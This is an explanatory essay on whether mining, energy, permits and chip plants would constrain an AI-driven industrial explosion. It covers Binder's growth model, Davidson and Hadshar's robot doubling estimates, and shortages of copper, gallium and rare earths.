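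Despite their different conclusions, Lux and the Payne researchers both expect problems with electricity before problems with the amount of ore, but they disagree about processing. Lux agrees that China's control of rare earths is a high risk and that a parallel supply chain is very unlikely, but it thinks data centers need so little of these metals that sources such as mine waste might be enough. The Payne researchers expect a lack of processing capacity to become a constraint in its own right.

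Events so far support Lux's view of chips. Chipmakers have kept working through China's restrictions on yttrium, gallium and germanium, although some of their suppliers had to stop work. Payne's view fits electrical equipment better. Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron and a little silicon. Mills roll and heat it to align its crystals, which reduces energy losses. This steel makes up about 20 percent of the cost of a power transformer, according to The Oregon Group. Iron and silicon are plentiful, but only a limited number of mills can make the steel.

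## Would automated labor speed up mining?

Automated labor would speed up mining, but much less than it would speed up manufacturing. Robots could drill, build and run plants around the clock, and in theory a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. But new mines would still need permits, and construction takes only about two of the 17 years between discovering a copper deposit and mining it. Automation would probably help most with materials such as gallium, where increasing output requires more chemical plants rather than more mines.

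### Robots that build robots

*Explosive Growth from AI*, an Epoch AI review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that labor is probably the only key input that can't readily grow in step with the economy. Workers, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. That limit would disappear if AI-run robots could do all physical work, including building more robots.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines would build things atom by atom.

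Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year. One of their methods compares the value of what factories own with the value they add each year. US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year, so factories that made only more factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

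They also calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as a laborer earning $40,000 a year, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would require new factories, which would have to pay for themselves within a year or two instead of ten. After accounting for that, and for savings on human engineers and managers, they again estimate about a year. They are not very confident in this figure, and their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

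Davidson and Hadshar discuss raw materials only in footnotes. They guess that shortages won't limit growth, because people have always overcome them by using less, switching materials or improving mining. They expect energy to be the eventual limit. Their factory estimate leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories.

### Binder's growth model

Damon Binder includes mines and power plants in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. He adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

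Binder then calculates how fast the economy could grow if people consumed nothing and all output went into expansion. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A is the goods used up in production, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment needed. The value of *g* that solves this with positive output in every industry is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

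For example, suppose an economy makes only machines, and making $1 of machines uses up 50 cents' worth of machines and wears out another 5 cents' worth. That leaves 45 cents for expansion. If producing $1 a year requires a stock of machines worth 75 cents, the stock can grow by 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds costs. Round-the-clock work still includes stops for maintenance.

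| Cost added | Growth rate, current working hours | Growth rate, round-the-clock work | Doubling time, round-the-clock work, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labor is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Replacing workers costs little in this model. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can do the work of about four people because it can work around the clock. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and can replace more than 100 workers. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker took ten times as much computing to replace, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

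He assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. Six months is consistent with a construction time of about a year, since builders add the materials gradually and the average delay per ton is only half that time. With these delays, the growth rate is 0.59, which would make the economy 80 percent larger after one year.

### Why expensive metals hardly matter in the model

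Binder's estimates for individual metals imply that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. He puts the combined effect on the growth rate at about 0.02 a year.

Mines' capital needs have little effect on growth because mines are such a small part of the economy. Doubling the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.786, or by a quarter of a percent. These mines must therefore account for about a quarter of a percent of the capital in Binder's fast-growing economy. Even if they needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would still be 0.751.

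Energy has a much larger effect. Doubling the capital needed for oil and gas would lower the growth rate to 0.730, and quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. If solar panels and batteries replaced fossil fuels, the growth rate would be about 0.45, even at the lower costs projected for 2030. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls oil the one resource that would truly run short.

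### The first doubling

All these rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of the industries needed for growth. Primary metals make up 0.6 percent of US output today, compared with 6.7 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Machinery's share would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. The world would probably need a smaller shift than the United States, which imports many of its metals and machines.

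Binder modeled this transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. In his model, a planner keeps consumption at or above today's level and invests to grow the economy as fast as possible. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. If the planner invests half of all output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. With 30 percent invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

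Mining would probably hold back metal production more than the model allows for. Smelters can't double their output within months unless they get twice as much ore or scrap. Even during the First World War, American copper output took two years to rise 75 percent. The average delay is about half the construction time, so the six-month and one-year delays imply that mines take about one and two years to build. An average copper mine takes 2.3 years.

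Working longer hours would not help much either, because large mines already run day and night in shifts. Binder estimates how much more mines could produce by running nonstop from a baseline of 46 hours a week, the average for an American miner, but large mines have far less idle time than that baseline implies.

A long construction time doesn't by itself cap the growth rate, because companies can start more mines in advance. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, they would have to start about four copper mines for each one that opens. If they had to plan for the whole 17 years from discovery, they would have to start more than 20,000. Growth that fast is therefore possible only if companies rely on deposits they already know about and governments approve mines much faster.

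### Small materials that cost little

A material can stop production even if it accounts for almost none of the cost. If a product needs fixed amounts of several inputs and has no substitutes for them, its maximum output is

min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

where x₁ is the supply of the first input and a₁ the amount in each unit. If gallium output grew 40 percent a year while everything else grew 80 percent, products that need gallium could grow only 40 percent a year once stocks ran out.

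Binder's method assumes fixed amounts, but only for whole industries. His tables put gold and silver in the same mining industry as iron, so in the model an extra dollar's worth of iron ore can make up for a missing dollar's worth of gold ore. Gallium production is far too small to have its own industry in the tables. At the Chinese price, the world's yearly output is worth about $280 million. If the price rose a hundredfold, that output would still cost only about 0.02 percent of the world economy, so the model would show almost no effect. Yet without gallium, manufacturers could not make the gallium arsenide lasers used in many optical links.

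The problem is worse because the transition model keeps US imports and exports at today's level, so American producers have to supply everything else the growing industries need. The model therefore assumes that these producers could quickly build industries that hardly exist in the United States today, such as new gallium production.

Building the robots would strain another small market, the one for rare earths. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, and his faster scenario reaches hundreds of millions within eight years. If each robot's motors contained two kilograms of rare-earth magnets, 100 million robots would need about 60,000 tons of rare earths, roughly as much neodymium and praseodymium as the world's mines now produce in a year.

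A shortage of a material produced in small quantities is also comparatively cheap to fix. Alumina refineries already dissolve more than ten times as much gallium as the world recovers, so robots could increase output severalfold by building recovery units at existing refineries. AI might also help companies outside China design rare-earth separation plants, which they now struggle to do partly because they lack experience.

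Designers can avoid some materials. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs thin, short-lived solar panels for an economy that would replace them quickly. A 100-terawatt system, several times the world's present power use, would need 9.1 million tons of iodine, compared with reserves of 6.3 million, and more cesium than known reserves contain. He suggests taking iodine from seawater and using designs without cesium. The system's 88 million tons of copper would be less than a tenth of reserves but almost four years of present mine output.

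The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Even rapidly improving machines added little as long as people had to do the remaining tasks. This suggests that full automation could raise productivity greatly, but that a few tasks machines can't do could limit the gains.

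Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all do that one, so output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This argument applies less well to materials, because a worker can change jobs but an iron mine can't start producing gallium. But the same material can be put to different uses, so AI companies could use copper that would otherwise go to builders or gold that would otherwise go to jewelers.

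### Have materials ever stopped growth?

Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, so there is no reason to expect them to start just when robots become better than people at physical work. An automated economy would also have more labor and equipment for finding and extracting materials.

The historical evidence partly supports them. Copper output has grown 46-fold since 1900 without a clear long-run rise in its inflation-adjusted price. Modern economies also spend only a small share of their income on raw materials, which suggests that more materials would not have made them grow much faster. Oil shortages did contribute to recessions in the 1970s, but growth resumed.

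The weakness of this argument is that past growth was slow. Copper output doubled about every 23 years, which gave companies time to take a mine from discovery to production before output doubled again. If output doubled every 1.2 years, it would double 14 times in the 17 years it now takes to bring a new copper mine into production. Even if mines could keep up, they would exhaust the 1.5 billion tons in the identified deposits in about six years.

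The solar boom is a better guide to what happens when demand grows that fast. Solar installations grew about 60 percent a year between 2004 and 2010. Polysilicon ran short, but new plants ended the shortage within about four years. That is encouraging for materials that need only new plants, but it is weak evidence of how fast copper supply can grow, because copper needs new mines.

The risk of a lasting shortage also depends on how much the economy grows. The world economy has become perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times as large since people began farming, so another tenfold increase without a lasting shortage would not be surprising. Extrapolating to a thousandfold increase would be much less certain, especially within a few decades.

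Erdil and Besiroglu find that claims about physical limits often fail because the world uses far less than those limits allow. This is a good reply to people who think the Earth is about to run out of copper or energy, but it doesn't settle how quickly an industry can approach a distant limit, which is the main difficulty for mining. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth from AI by the end of the century at about even and consider high confidence unwarranted.

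### Permits and deposits

Robots would speed up some stages of a mine more than others. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a large plant in three to six months instead of one or two years, about four times as fast. The table applies the same factor to copper mines, using S&P Global's averages for each stage. The faster cases are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| What becomes faster | Discovery, studies and lawsuits, years | Decision to build, years | Construction, years | Total, years |
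|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| Construction, four times as fast | 12.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 15.4 |
| The same, with discovery and studies twice as fast | 6.1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Every stage, four times as fast | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

AI could write permit applications and help officials review them. But some environmental studies need at least a year of measurements of water and wildlife, and neighbors can still object or sue. A government that wanted more metal could change its rules, as several did in wartime, but it would have to choose to do so, however much labor was available.

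Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one. If one state or country banned the robots, companies could build elsewhere, and the places that allowed the robots would become much richer. This argument is stronger for factories than for mines, because a company can't move a deposit. Copper is common enough that companies could look for countries with faster approval, but even in Laos, where mines have opened relatively quickly, the average lead time is ten years.

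Automated labor would make it cheaper to build refineries outside China, which would probably make China's export controls somewhat less effective over time. Until those refineries opened, their future customers would still depend on Chinese export licenses.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if its owners invested for fast growth, and he includes delays for construction but not for permits.

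### Chip plants

Robots could also build chip plants, whose chips could run more robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls this the chip production feedback loop. Whether chips would run short before metals depends largely on how much computing it takes to replace a worker.

In Binder's main estimate, one server can replace 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would then take 1.2 million servers with about 10 million chips, fewer than the roughly 15 million AI chips that companies already buy each year. But his figure for the human brain's computing power comes from an estimate whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing, the United States alone would need about a billion chips, or more than 60 years of sales at the present rate.

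In an online discussion, Binder (writing as djbinder) doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, because they are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs and companies could make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. He said he had not studied the question in detail, and that his tables could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. In the fourth part of his series, he says that chips and robots could plausibly limit growth more than mining and smelting, because their supply chains are much longer.

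The lead times support that concern. A leading-edge chip plant now takes four or five years to build. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, a plant that took four years would open when the economy was ten times as large as when construction began. Companies would have to build for that future demand from the start, and they would need enough lithography machines and other specialized equipment. Robots could shorten construction, but the equipment makers would have to expand too. If replacing workers takes much more computing than Binder assumes, a shortage of chip plants would probably limit growth in the first years of an industrial explosion more than a shortage of metal would.
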